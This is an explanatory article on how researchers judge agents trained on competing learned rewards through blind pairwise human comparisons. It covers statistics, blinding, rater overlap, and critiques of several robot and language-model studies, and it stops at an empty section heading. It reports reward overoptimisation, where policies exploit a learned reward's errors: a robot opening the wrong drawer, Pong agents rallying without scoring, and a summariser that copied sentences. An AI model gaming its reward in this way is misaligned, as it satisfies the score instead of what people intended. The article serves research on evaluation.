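# Human Pairwise Evaluation of Agents Trained on Different Learned Rewards

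## Rewards, policies and blind comparisons

In human pairwise evaluation, a person compares two agents' attempts at a task and picks the better one. Researchers use this method when they have trained agents on competing reward functions and have no trusted measure of success to determine which reward worked best. The agents may be simulated or physical robots, game players or language models.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The function that produces the numbers is the reward. The agent's resulting decision rule is its policy, and the record of one attempt by a policy (a video, a log, a text) is a trajectory. A programmer can write the reward by hand for a game with a score, but it is much less clear what to write for scrambling an egg. Researchers can instead collect human judgements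 of behaviour and fit a function to them, which produces a learned reward. Different judgements or fitting methods give different rewards, and agents trained on different rewards behave differently.

### Learning a reward from choices

The usual method dates back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the score. Three processes ran in parallel. The first ran the policy and trained it to produce trajectories with a higher total predicted reward. The second cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories and sent them to a rater, who picked one, marked the two as equal or declared them impossible to compare. The third refitted the reward function to all the choices collected so far. The improved policy then supplied new clips.

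Raters needed three to five seconds for a typical pair. With 700 choices, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari agents needed 5,500 choices, and their results were more mixed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices made in under an hour, although no reward function existed for that task.

The fitting step needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. Let a be the predicted reward summed over clip A, and b the same sum for clip B. The probability that the rater picks A is then

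P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a - b)))

If a = 2.0 and b = 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 0.69 probability that the rater picks A. If the rater picks A, the reward function's penalty is -ln(0.69), about 0.37. If the rater picks B, the penalty is -ln(0.31), about 1.17. Training adjusts the function to reduce the total penalty over all recorded choices. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the predicted probability from 69% to 67%.

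The same formula works for whole policies. There a and b are the strengths of two policies, estimated from how often raters choose each. Evaluators often print such strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On the common 400-point version, a lead of d points corresponds to a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. The two formulas describe one curve in different units: a difference of 1 in Bradley-Terry strength equals about 174 Elo points, and the 0.8 of the example would be a lead of 139. Only the gaps carry meaning. A rating of 1,200 by itself is no evidence of anything.

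### Why the reward's own score cannot settle the matter

If a team has fitted two rewards and trained a policy on each, the easiest test would be to look up the average score each policy earns from its own reward and pick the policy with the higher average.

Scores from different learned rewards can't be compared directly, because their units are arbitrary. In the formula, a = 102.0 and b = 101.2 give the same 69% as any other two scores 0.8 apart, since choices between clips of equal length fix only differences. Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to an average of zero for this reason, and in the appendix of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) they also call the scale arbitrary. Doubling every reward moves the predicted probabilities further from 50%, but a more careful rater would have the same effect. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning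 from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe a coefficient for the rater's precision that multiplies the scores, and note that it can't be identified without a known reward to calibrate against.

Two rewards can differ at every step and still rank all policies the same way. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a positive factor and a "potential shaping" term, γΦ(s′) - Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number (the potential) to each state, s and s′ are the current and next states, and γ is the discount on later rewards. When these terms are discounted and summed over an attempt, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. If the final state's potential is fixed, what remains depends on the starting state, which the policy does not influence, so the ordering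 of policies stays the same, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) likewise acknowledge that the comparisons used in their own method "do not uniquely identify the per-step reward function". If one policy averages 9.1 under one reward and another averages 4.3 under a different reward, those averages are therefore no reason to prefer either policy.

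Scoring both policies with a single reward puts their scores in the same units but leaves a worse problem. Only one of the policies was trained on that reward, and its training has already searched for behaviour that the reward scores highly, including behaviour that it scores highly by mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured the effect on a simulated robot instructed to open the middle drawer. They trained copies of one starting policy on Robometer, a learned reward that scores camera images against an instruction, and other copies on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task.

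| Change after training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on true completion |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer score | +0.137 | +0.062 |
| Task success | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Failures that opened the wrong drawer | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

The Robometer-trained policies scored much higher on Robometer than the other policies. Their success rate rose slightly less, a difference that could be due to chance, and they opened the wrong drawer far more often (by 9.2 ± 3.8 points). Robometer barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. It looked accurate overall because most of the starting policy's failures were attempts that made no progress, and it scored those low. In a second set of runs from a different starting policy, the two groups ended with nearly the same Robometer score, but the Robometer-trained policies still had 5.3 points more wrong-drawer failures.

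Language model researchers call the general pattern overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold reward first rose and then fell as training moved the policy away from its starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that this fall is not inevitable, using the example of a learned reward that equals the true one plus a constant. Such a reward still ranks outputs perfectly even though every score is wrong, so using it to pick the best of many outputs does no systematic harm. The harm depends on whether the errors lie where training pushes the policy, and because the score gives no way to check this, somebody outside the training loop has to look at the behaviour.

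### From intent to a second rater

A person intends something, a rater makes choices, researchers fit a reward to those choices, training turns the reward into a policy, the policy produces a trajectory, and a second rater judges the trajectory. Each step can introduce its own kind of error.

- Between intent and the first rater's choice, the trouble is what the rater can see and what the instructions ask for. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint torques from their robot tasks because nobody can see torque in a video.
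- Between choice and learned reward, the fit is imperfect. The reward for robot navigation in *CHOP* (2026) agrees with 83% of human comparisons that played no part in training, so it contradicts roughly one in six.
- Between reward and policy, training finds high-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted. When Christiano and colleagues collected choices only at the beginning, some Pong agents learned not to lose points without learning to score any, and rallied on and on. Luck matters here too, since the same reward can yield different policies from different training seeds, the random starting points of training.
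- Between policy and trajectory, the rater gets one attempt out of many possible ones, and it may have been a lucky attempt or an easy scene.
- Between trajectory and the second rater's choice, the rater may misread the video, favour one side of the screen or know which policy the researchers are hoping for.

The second judgement is meant to catch faults in the reward and the policy. The blind procedure is there to keep chance features of the scene and the rater's habits from producing the same pattern of choices as those faults, since the choices would then not show whether the reward or policy was at fault.

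### A blind comparison, step by step

Nayak and colleagues trained an off-road robot in simulation and used a compact version of nearly the whole procedure. Studies on physical robots cover the steps that a simulator makes easy.

The first step is to give both policies the same starting scene, goal and instruction, so that the two resulting trajectories form a matched pair. Otherwise one policy may do better only because it started from easier conditions, and this effect can be large. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies with success rates of 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the five starting layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had happened to get the easy layouts and the other the hard ones, two similar policies could have appeared very different. A simulator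 can reload a scene exactly, but with a physical robot someone has to rebuild it. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restored each layout from reference photographs and, before scoring, excluded five sets of trials because their layouts could not be reproduced reliably.

Next, both policies run. On hardware the order matters, because light changes, parts wear and operators get tired. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) the operator runs every policy from one starting condition, in random order and without knowing which is which, before moving on to the next condition. Any drift in conditions then affects all the policies about equally, and the operator cannot take more care with a preferred policy. Such drift can be large. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding policy after their lab was reorganised, and it failed all eight attempts, though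 it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 from the same layouts. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) goes further by having software pick the next policy under an alias. The operator only carries out the trial, and the outcome is assessed separately.

The trajectories then get neutral labels, A and B, in place of names such as "baseline" and "ours". This keeps raters from favoring a method because they expect it to win or feel loyal to it. Raters can have a stake in the result. For example, the only rater in the human evaluation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, was one of the paper's authors.

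Randomising the sides keeps a rater's habit of choosing one side from favouring either policy. A rater with no preference between two policies might still click on the left-hand video 60% of the time. A policy that always appears on the left would then get a preference rate of 60%. If a coin toss decides the side for each pair, its expected rate is 50%, though the habit still adds noise. Similar care is needed with machine judges. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) has a model compare robot videos in both orders and combines the two results.

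The rater must not see the reward values either. Someone who reads "0.91" under one clip and "0.47" under the other will tend to choose the clip with the higher value, and the human judgement is then no longer an independent check on the reward.

The software stores a key, a file recording which policy was behind which label in every pair. It should write the key at the moment of randomisation, so that nobody can reconstruct the assignment later from memory or wishful thinking. The raters then make their choices, and in most studies they can also call a tie or skip a pair. They need a criterion fixed in advance, because even experts disagree without one. Three of the researchers who wrote the Kress-Gazit paper watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success.

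No one opens the key or counts the results until all the choices are in. People who unblind early may be tempted to stop while their policy is ahead, or to find reasons to exclude the pairs it lost.

Even when a policy's name is hidden, raters may recognise it by its behaviour. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained classifier identified which of five chat models had written a text 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Its accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of a single model family, against 25% by chance, and 96.8% between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. That last case is the closest to comparing two policies with a common origin and different training. Asking the models for plain text without formatting lowered accuracy only a little. Human raters have not studied thousands of labelled samples per model, so these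 results show that the signal exists but not how much of it people notice. But a developer who has watched one robot take wide turns for a month will recognise it without being told its name. Outside raters are therefore the better choice, though they too may learn to recognise a policy after a few dozen pairs.

### Comparisons for training and comparisons for evaluation

The comparisons used to train a reward function differ in almost every respect from those used to evaluate finished agents, though the raters' tasks look alike and papers often describe them in the same words. Christiano and colleagues drew their training clips from one policy that was still learning. The clips almost never started from the same state, and the software prioritised pairs on which several copies of the reward function disagreed, because those were expected to be most informative. This selection uses raters'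 time sensibly, but it favours hard cases, so the results are a poor estimate of how often people prefer one finished agent to another.

Comparisons for evaluation come after training. Raters compare matched pairs of outputs, usually whole attempts, from finished policies, and their judgments are used to calculate a preference rate instead of a reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small example with language models. Three non-expert raters compared 150 anonymised pairs of answers, one from the model before reinforcement learning and one from after, in random order, and marked each pair as a win, a tie or a loss.

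Evaluating a policy with the same comparisons that trained its reward would be circular, because the reward has already been fitted to those answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore calls for held-out human judgements of the final system, however high its reward-model score. Using new pairs but the same raters leaves a subtler problem. If those raters prefer the policy, this shows that the reward captured their taste, which other people may not share. The 2017 experiments do not test for this, because Christiano and colleagues used pairwise choices only for training. They judged the finished agents by the true score where there was one, and for the backflip they published a video.

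## Three raters and an off-road robot

Nayak and colleagues tested whether a learned reward improves when people explain their choices. Someone who picks one drive over another may have liked the wide berth around an obstacle, the smooth steering or the short route, and the choice alone doesn't show which. The researchers collected reasons along with choices, fitted rewards with and without the reasons, trained a simulated robot on each reward, and had three people compare the results blind.

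The robot drives to a goal in a two-dimensional off-road simulator with fixed obstacles of various sizes. It controls its forward speed and turning rate. Its motion has a random component, so the same commands don't always produce the same path.

### Four ways to fit the same choices

Existing controllers, either a pretrained policy or a planner, produced the training clips. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, unlike those used by Christiano and colleagues. For each pair, a person picked the better clip and ticked one or more reason tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The dataset has 350 comparisons. The researchers kept 35 of them (10%) for validation, so a single pair changes the validation accuracy by almost three percentage points.

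The reward itself is a small neural network with one hidden layer. At each step it takes in measurements such as progress, distance to the goal and distance to the nearest obstacle, and puts out a number. The sum of these numbers over a clip, with later steps discounted, goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The four versions differ in what the fitting penalises:

- Preference only: the network pays the Bradley-Terry penalty and nothing else, so it only has to score the chosen clip above the rejected one.
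- Preference plus reasons: a second output must also predict which tags the person ticked for the chosen clip. Both outputs use the same hidden layer, so a network that has to predict "safe clearance" has a motive to register clearance. Errors on the tags count at a weight of 0.2.
- Preference plus regularisation: the network pays extra for large rewards and for rewards that jump from one step to the next, at a weight of 0.001. This penalty contains no information from people.
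- Preference plus both additions, which the paper calls the full objective.

After fitting, the researchers froze each reward and trained the robot on

total reward = task reward + λ × learned reward

with both parts normalised and λ set to 0.1 or 0.2. The task reward gives a large bonus for reaching the goal and large penalties for collisions and for leaving the area. It also has smaller terms for progress, closeness to obstacles and control effort. It therefore discouraged close passes and jerky steering before any human judgement came in, and the learned reward could only shift the balance.

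### The preference rates

Three raters judged matched pairs of trajectories blind, with neutral A/B labels, randomised policies and hidden reward values. For each pair, they chose one trajectory or skipped. The researchers pooled each rater's choices over all runs and seeds into one preference rate per policy, then reported the mean and standard deviation of the three raters' rates.

| Weight λ | Objective | Preference rate (%) | Success (%) | Obstacle clearance | Path length |
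|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preference only | 33.1 ± 6.4 | 66.7 ± 4.7 | 1.82 | 11.44 |
| 0.1 | + reasons | 65.4 ± 7.2 | 73.3 ± 0.0 | 1.90 | 11.25 |
| 0.1 | + regularisation | 68.3 ± 8.1 | 75.0 ± 2.4 | 1.80 | 11.16 |
| 0.1 | + both | 67.2 ± 5.1 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 1.99 | 11.29 |
| 0.2 | Preference only | 23.1 ± 4.9 | 65.0 ± 2.4 | 1.78 | 11.72 |
| 0.2 | + reasons | 66.6 ± 4.7 | 68.3 ± 2.4 | 2.01 | 11.65 |
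| 0.2 | + regularisation | 81.8 ± 4.1 | 81.7 ± 7.1 | 2.05 | 12.04 |
| 0.2 | + both | 80.0 ± 4.7 | 73.3 ± 4.7 | 2.18 | 11.20 |

Success means reaching the goal without a collision. At weight 0.2, the four objectives rank in the same order by preference and by success, with regularisation alone at the top. The full objective ranks first on clearance. The regularised policy also takes the longest path, although "shorter path" was one of the reasons people gave in training.

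At weight 0.1 the rankings differ more. Regularisation alone has the highest preference rate but the lowest clearance, while the full objective has the highest success and clearance. But the top three preference rates are within three points of each other, and clearance varies by 0.20 to 0.30 between runs, so most of these reversals may be noise.

The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the order. Adding reasons at weight 0.2 raised the preference rate by 43.5 points but success by only 3.3, so the raters can't have been responding mainly to how often the robot arrived. They may have been responding to clearance, which rose from 1.78 to 2.01. But at weight 0.1, regularisation raised the preference rate by 35 points while clearance did not change.

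In a separate test, a robot trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 67.5% of attempts, compared with 77.5% for a robot with a learned reward at weight 0.2. Nayak and colleagues don't specify which objective produced the 77.5%, and it matches none of the four success rates in the table at that weight. The preference-only policies, at 66.7% and 65.0%, did no better than the task-only robot. The table gives no preference rate for the task-only robot, so it is unclear whether raters would have picked the preference-only policies over it.

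### Missing details

Several facts that a reader needs to interpret these rates are absent from Nayak and colleagues' account:

- The number of pairs. A rate of two in three could come from 30 comparisons or from 3,000.
- The number of skips, and whether they stay in the denominator, where enough of them could by themselves hold down a figure like 23.1%.
- The opponent in each rate.
- Whether raters saw pairs in which both robots failed. The paper's illustrated comparisons use successful runs only. If the blind study applied the same filter, no rater ever saw a collision, and the rates describe driving style among successes.
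- Who the raters were, and whether they had also labelled the 350 training pairs.

These details take little space to report. *PAWS* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robot arms, reports in two sentences that its training choices came from ten labellers who weren't authors, each making 50 comparisons per task, for a total of 500 per task. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, the image-generator study whose only rater was an author, is much weaker evidence, but it states that it used the first 30 test prompts, one judgement per comparison and a tie option, so readers can judge how much to discount it.

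The most serious omission is the opponent's identity, because a win rate depends on which policy it was measured against. If every policy had met every other policy equally often, the four win rates at each weight would average about 50%, since each win for one policy would be a loss for another. They average 58.5% at weight 0.1 and 62.9% at weight 0.2, so the policies were not compared this way.

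The preference-only policy may have been the common opponent. If so, and if skips were left out, its own rate would be roughly 100% minus the average of the other three. That gives 33.0% at weight 0.1 and 23.9% at weight 0.2, close to the printed 33.1% and 23.1%. The match and the table's caption, which calls preference-only the baseline, suggest this reading but don't prove it. If it is correct, the 23.1% reflects the same comparisons as the other three rates and is not a separate finding.

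The other obvious candidate is the robot trained on the task reward alone. In that case 23.1% would be striking, because a reward fitted to human choices would have made people like the robot less than one trained with no human input. The paper doesn't say which candidate it was, though one sentence would have been enough.

### What three raters support

The 4.7 in 66.6 ± 4.7 is the standard deviation of three numbers, one per rater, and describes how far apart those raters were. The range from 62% to 71% is therefore not a margin of error for the true rate. Calculating the uncertainty of the raters' average takes two more steps.

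Dividing by the square root of the number of raters gives the standard error, 4.7 / √3 = 2.7. A 95% interval then multiplies this by a factor from the t distribution, which allows for the fact that the spread itself is an estimate. With many raters the factor is 1.96. With three raters there are two degrees of freedom (the number of raters minus one), and the factor is 4.30:

66.6 ± 4.30 × 2.7 = 66.6 ± 11.7

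The interval runs from about 55% to 78%. It assumes that the three raters are a random sample of the people whose opinion matters, and that rates across such people roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with three values.

The same calculation for the preference-only policy at weight 0.2 gives 11% to 35%, well below the 55% to 78% for the policy with reasons, so disagreement between raters probably doesn't explain the gap. The intervals for regularisation alone (72% to 92%) and the full objective (68% to 92%) overlap too much to show which is better. At weight 0.1, the intervals for reasons (48% to 83%) and regularisation (48% to 88%) both include 50%. Because the same three people judged all the policies, calculating the differences separately for each rater could give more precise comparisons, but the paper doesn't report the individual rates needed to do this.

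None of these intervals accounts for chance variation between training runs, because Nayak and colleagues pooled each rater's choices over runs and seeds before they computed the spread. If one reward happened to get a good seed, all three raters would see the same policy drive well and agree about it, so the standard deviation would stay small. A different seed might have reversed the result, and having more raters watch the same policies would not reveal this.

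Each success rate may come from only two runs of 30 attempts, since all eight means and standard deviations in that column are exactly what two such runs would produce. This is an inference, because the paper mentions only 30 rollouts and "multiple policy seeds". If it is right, the 81.7 ± 7.1 comes from one run with 23 successes and another with 26, and adding reasons at weight 0.2 raised the number of successes from 39 to 41 out of 60.

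Language model researchers had the same problem even with far more comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared models on 1,024 text excerpts, with three raters for each, but left error bars off its chart of preference rates. The researchers explained that the largest source of variance was randomness across training runs, for which they had no estimate.

### When the same people train and judge

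Nayak and colleagues don't identify the people who labelled the training pairs. If the three blind raters were among them, the evaluation is partly circular, and a high preference rate shows that the robot's behavior matches those three people's preferences.

Suppose all three raters are impatient and dislike a robot that slows down near obstacles, though other people would find the slowing reassuring. They reject slow clips in training, so the fitted reward penalises slowing and the trained robot keeps its speed up. In the blind study, the three prefer that robot. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because the raters can favour the same behaviour without knowing which robot is which. A rater who overlooks a danger in the training clips will probably also overlook it in the study.

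*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this kind of evaluation "perilous", and its own summarisation results illustrate why. Its raters, hired through one labelling company, judged the finished models under the same instructions as in training. They preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source, and copying just the first three sentences also beat the human summaries, for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. If the raters were biased towards copied text, the model would have learned that bias in training and then scored well because of it. On four-way choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the hired raters only 46%, which is some evidence that the raters had different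 preferences.

The remedy is to bring in evaluators who labelled none of the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the study behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 40 contractors for both labelling and evaluation, then hired a separate group only to evaluate. The new group ranked the models much as the original one had, and strongly preferred all the InstructGPT models to the GPT-3 baselines. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups, fitted rewards to four and tested them on the fifth. The rewards correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by held-out contractors, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were fitted to.

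A drop of under three points is reassuring, though it may not transfer to a robot study with a handful of labellers. InstructGPT's raters had long written instructions and could question the researchers in a shared chat room, which pushes people towards a common standard. The separate group also came from the same vendors. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested language-understanding models on examples written by people whose work was not in the training data, and found bias towards the training annotators in two of three datasets. Datasets in which a few people wrote most of the examples were more prone to it. The effect may be smaller for comparisons, because writing an example reflects more of a person's habits than clicking on a video does, but the study's recommendation to have different people label the training and test sets applies equally well.

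Extra comparisons can't substitute for extra people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, distinguish predicting new choices by the same raters from predicting the choices of anyone in the population. For the second they derive a bound on how far a reward's measured error can lie from its true error. Its main term grows with the square root of

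(W / n + B) / m

where m is the number of raters, n the number of comparisons from each, W the variation in error within one rater's comparisons, and B the variation between raters. Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks W / n towards zero but never touches B. With three raters, B / 3 remains after a million comparisons. For a fixed total, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a fresh draw of rater.

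### The case for using the same people

Sometimes the goal is to match the preferences of particular people. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward that always picks the majority's answer leaves 49% dissatisfied. Fitting a separate reward to each person could satisfy nearly everyone, and each person is the natural judge of their own reward.

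A wheelchair is an even clearer case, because a stranger's opinion of the ride would be irrelevant. *ChairNav* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a self-driving wheelchair to its user by training on the 1,117 moments in five drives when that user took over with the joystick. On the same 1.61 km pavement route, the average distance between takeovers rose from 29.2 to 57.4 metres. However, the result comes from one recorded trial per policy. Of the 27 takeovers that disappeared, 23 were corrections to the left, while corrections to the right stayed at 12. That looks as much like a corrected steering fault as a learned preference, and the researchers acknowledge that takeovers reflect both. They also say that personalisation across different users is unverified.

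A better design recruits many people and has each person judge their own system. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) did this for a feeding robot in an online study with 60 participants. Before each of five meals, a participant saw two plans covering such things as plate position, dipping sauce and whether the robot should speak. One plan came from a version that learned from that participant's feedback and the other from a version that did not, labelled Option A and Option B at random. Participants significantly preferred the learning version at every meal after the first, which served as a control because that version had not yet received any feedback. Each participant judged the system they had trained, but always on a new meal, and the claim rests on 60 people instead of one. The claim is about the method, which adapts to each user, so no participant's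 robot has to suit anyone else.

Nayak and colleagues describe their rewards as aligned with human preferences in general, and they did not fit any reward to an individual. Evidence for that alignment has to come from people who did not contribute to the training data.

### What the reason tags added

Nayak and colleagues conclude that the results support the benefit of reason supervision, and also that preference learning with regularisation is "a strong alternative to the full objective". They add that the relative benefits depend on the weight and the measure. This summarises their table fairly, and they are more candid here than in the abstract, where they present the reasons as the main advance.

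The four objectives cover every combination of tags and regularisation, so they show the effect of tags with and without regularisation at each weight. Without regularisation, tags raised the preference rate by 32.3 points at weight 0.1 and by 43.5 at weight 0.2. With regularisation, they changed it by -1.1 and -1.8. Regularisation alone, which uses no human explanations, raised it by 35.2 and 58.7. Tags therefore improved a bad reward, but a generic penalty improved it at least as much, and once that penalty was there, the raters showed no preference for the robot whose reward was also trained with tags. The tags may still have helped in ways the raters didn't notice, since the objective with both additions had the highest clearance at both weights.

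One explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that the preference-only reward was erratic late in each drive. The listed discount is 0.9 per step, so 22 steps into a clip, a reward counts about a tenth as much as at the start, and the choices barely constrain later rewards. Both additions act on all steps equally. If that is why they helped, the content of the reasons hardly mattered. Shuffling the tags among the training pairs would test this. If the preference rate didn't drop, the gain had nothing to do with why people chose as they did.

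## Humanoid running and agents given explicit rules

The three people who judged the off-road robot picked the drive they thought better, and Nayak and colleagues mention no written rule for judging it. Researchers can also write down what they wanted the agent to do and ask viewers whether it did that. A viewer can prefer one video but say that only the agent in the other did what was specified.

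Two studies each asked viewers one of these questions. In both, a language model wrote the rewards as computer code. The rewards weren't fitted to human judgements, so they aren't learned rewards in the sense used so far. But the evaluation problem is the same, because the researchers have no measure of success that they fully trust and need people to watch the agents. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) treat fitted and written rewards as cases of a single "reward design problem", which is to find the reward whose trained policy scores highest on a fitness function when the only way to learn a policy's fitness is to evaluate it. In their user study, the viewers serve as the fitness function.

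### A running style that was hard to score

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can observe. It wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the software trained a policy on each and measured its fitness. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with a log of how the value of each term changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds. The humanoid's fitness measured only forward speed, so the search was for the reward that made it run fastest.

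Ma and colleagues also tested whether people could ask for qualities that are hard to express as a score, such as a natural gait. They ran the procedure again with one candidate per round and replaced the training log with a person's comments. At one point the person objected that the behaviour "now looks like duck walk", with alternating legs but a very low torso. GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso, and the next policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then penalised unequal use of the legs but left out the low-torso penalty, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it.

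People can read a written reward, which is an advantage, but the hopping shows that reading it isn't always enough to predict how a robot will move. The code contains a term labelled as a reward for alternating leg movements, but the term only computes the difference between two readings at a single moment. A robot that held the two readings apart permanently would earn as much from it as one that alternated. The paper doesn't trace the hopping to this term, but a reader who trusted the label would have expected a run instead of the hop visible in the video.

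### Twenty viewers and one pair of policies

In the viewer test, 20 students watched two videos in random order and said which they preferred. One video showed the humanoid trained on the reward revised through human comments, and the other showed the humanoid trained on the best reward from the original search. The students were undergraduates and graduates with varying knowledge of reinforcement learning, and none had worked on the project.

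Fifteen of the 20 preferred the revised gait, although its forward velocity was 26% lower (5.58, against 7.53 for the original).

Ma and colleagues describe this as "a large majority" of their users. If the viewers had no preference and each answer were a coin toss, the probability of 15 or more votes for the revised gait would be

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.021

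where the six numbers count the ways of getting 15, 16 and so on up to 20 votes. An equally lopsided vote for the original would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.041. The exact 95% interval for the share of such viewers who prefer the revised gait runs from 51% to 91%. A large majority fits inside it, and so does a nearly even split. If one of the 15 had voted the other way, the p-value would have been 0.115.

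That calculation treats the 20 viewers as a sample of possible viewers, so it applies only to this pair of videos. The more interesting claim is that a person's comments lead to better gaits than an automatic search does. The study has a sample of one for that claim, because each way of writing rewards contributed one reward, one policy and one video.

To test the procedures, several people would need to hold separate conversations with GPT-4, and at least one policy would need to be trained on the outcome of each. The number needed depends on how much the results vary between conversations and training runs. As with the off-road robot, showing the same policies to more viewers would not help.

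The two methods also had different aims. The original search could choose the fastest result from up to 400 candidates, and nothing in it discouraged an ugly gait. The person writing comments watched the gait and asked for changes to it. The second method would be expected to produce a better-looking run, and the vote can't separate the benefit of human comments from the benefit of asking for a good gait. A fairer comparison would have used a reward that GPT-4 wrote after a single instruction to make the humanoid run upright and steadily.

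Ma and colleagues put the result under a heading about "aligned behavior" and report their own observation that the revised agent has a safer and more stable gait, as the person had instructed. The viewers gave only a preference, and the paper mentions no criterion or reasons for it. Some may have judged stability, and others may have picked the run that looked more human or less comical.

### Rules about order

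Qian and colleagues compared two ways of having a language model, GPT-4o, turn written rules into rewards for agents that work on two levels. A high-level policy picks a subtask, such as delivering a food parcel, and a low-level policy carries it out step by step. A flat reward depends only on the current state of the world and the current action. A hierarchical reward has two parts. The high-level part also depends on the previous subtask and the one the agent is about to start, and the low-level part also depends on the subtask under way. The researchers added each type of reward to an existing reward for completing the task.

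Viewers judged agents in two simulated settings, each with its own rules:

- In Rescue World, a robot collects food and medical supplies from a grid and delivers them. The persistence rule tells it to finish delivering one type before it switches to the other. The safety rule tells it to avoid yellow danger zones while it carries a supply, though it may cross them on the way to pick one up.
- In Kitchen, an agent makes a salad. The chopping rule is tomato first, then onion, then lettuce.

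A flat reward can't express the persistence rule. When the robot is empty-handed at the delivery point and both food and medicine remain on the map, which it should fetch next depends on what it has just delivered. The current state doesn't record that, so a flat reward has to give the same number whether the last delivery was food or medicine. The researchers prove more generally that if two sequences of subtasks lead to the same state and the rule prescribes a different next step after each, no function of state and action alone can encode the rule.

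GPT-4o wrote flat rewards anyway. One in the paper's appendix has a variable for the type of object last delivered, but sets it to -1 with a comment that the value should be inferred from context. No object has the type -1, so the bonus for persistence is never given. Reading the code is enough to find this fault. In Kitchen, a flat reward could in principle work because the state shows which ingredients are already chopped, but only one of GPT-4o's flat rewards implemented the rule.

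### Making sure that viewers knew the rule

Researchers can check whether participants understand a specification because questions about it, unlike questions about preference, have wrong answers. Qian and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned each to one of the settings. Participants read a description of the setting and then the rules, and answered questions about the rules, such as whether the robot would be considered safe if it went through danger zones while delivering food. Those who answered wrongly could continue the session, but the researchers later discarded all their data. That left 30 participants, 15 per setting, aged 20 to 67.

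A quarter of the sample is a lot to lose, but the safety rule shows why the loss was justified. A viewer who remembers only "avoid yellow" will mark down a robot that crosses a yellow zone empty-handed, although the rule permits this. With enough such viewers, a policy that follows the rule exactly would score below one that always avoids yellow zones.

Each participant watched six videos in Rescue World (three per method) and four in Kitchen (two per method). They could replay the videos and did not know how the researchers had designed the rewards. After each video they answered a factual question, such as what order the robot delivered the objects in, and then rated how well the behaviour matched the rules, from 1 (least aligned) to 5 (most aligned). If a participant got the factual question wrong, the researchers dropped only that participant's rating of that video.

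This second filter may have removed more ratings of robots that broke the persistence rule, because an alternating sequence is harder to remember than "food, food, medicine, medicine." Qian and colleagues don't report how many ratings they dropped from each side or mention the order of the videos. Neither point is likely to change the conclusion, because the gaps they found are so large.

An earlier, stronger filter limited viewers to policies that completed the task. This keeps ratings of persistence from becoming ratings of competence, but it also hides one of the flat rewards' main weaknesses: they led to successful policies less often than hierarchical rewards did. GPT-4o produced 24 candidate rewards per method and setting. The published percentages imply that 8 flat and 13 hierarchical candidates led to a policy that completed the task in Rescue World, and 10 flat and 14 hierarchical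 candidates did so in Kitchen.

### The ratings, and a check on them

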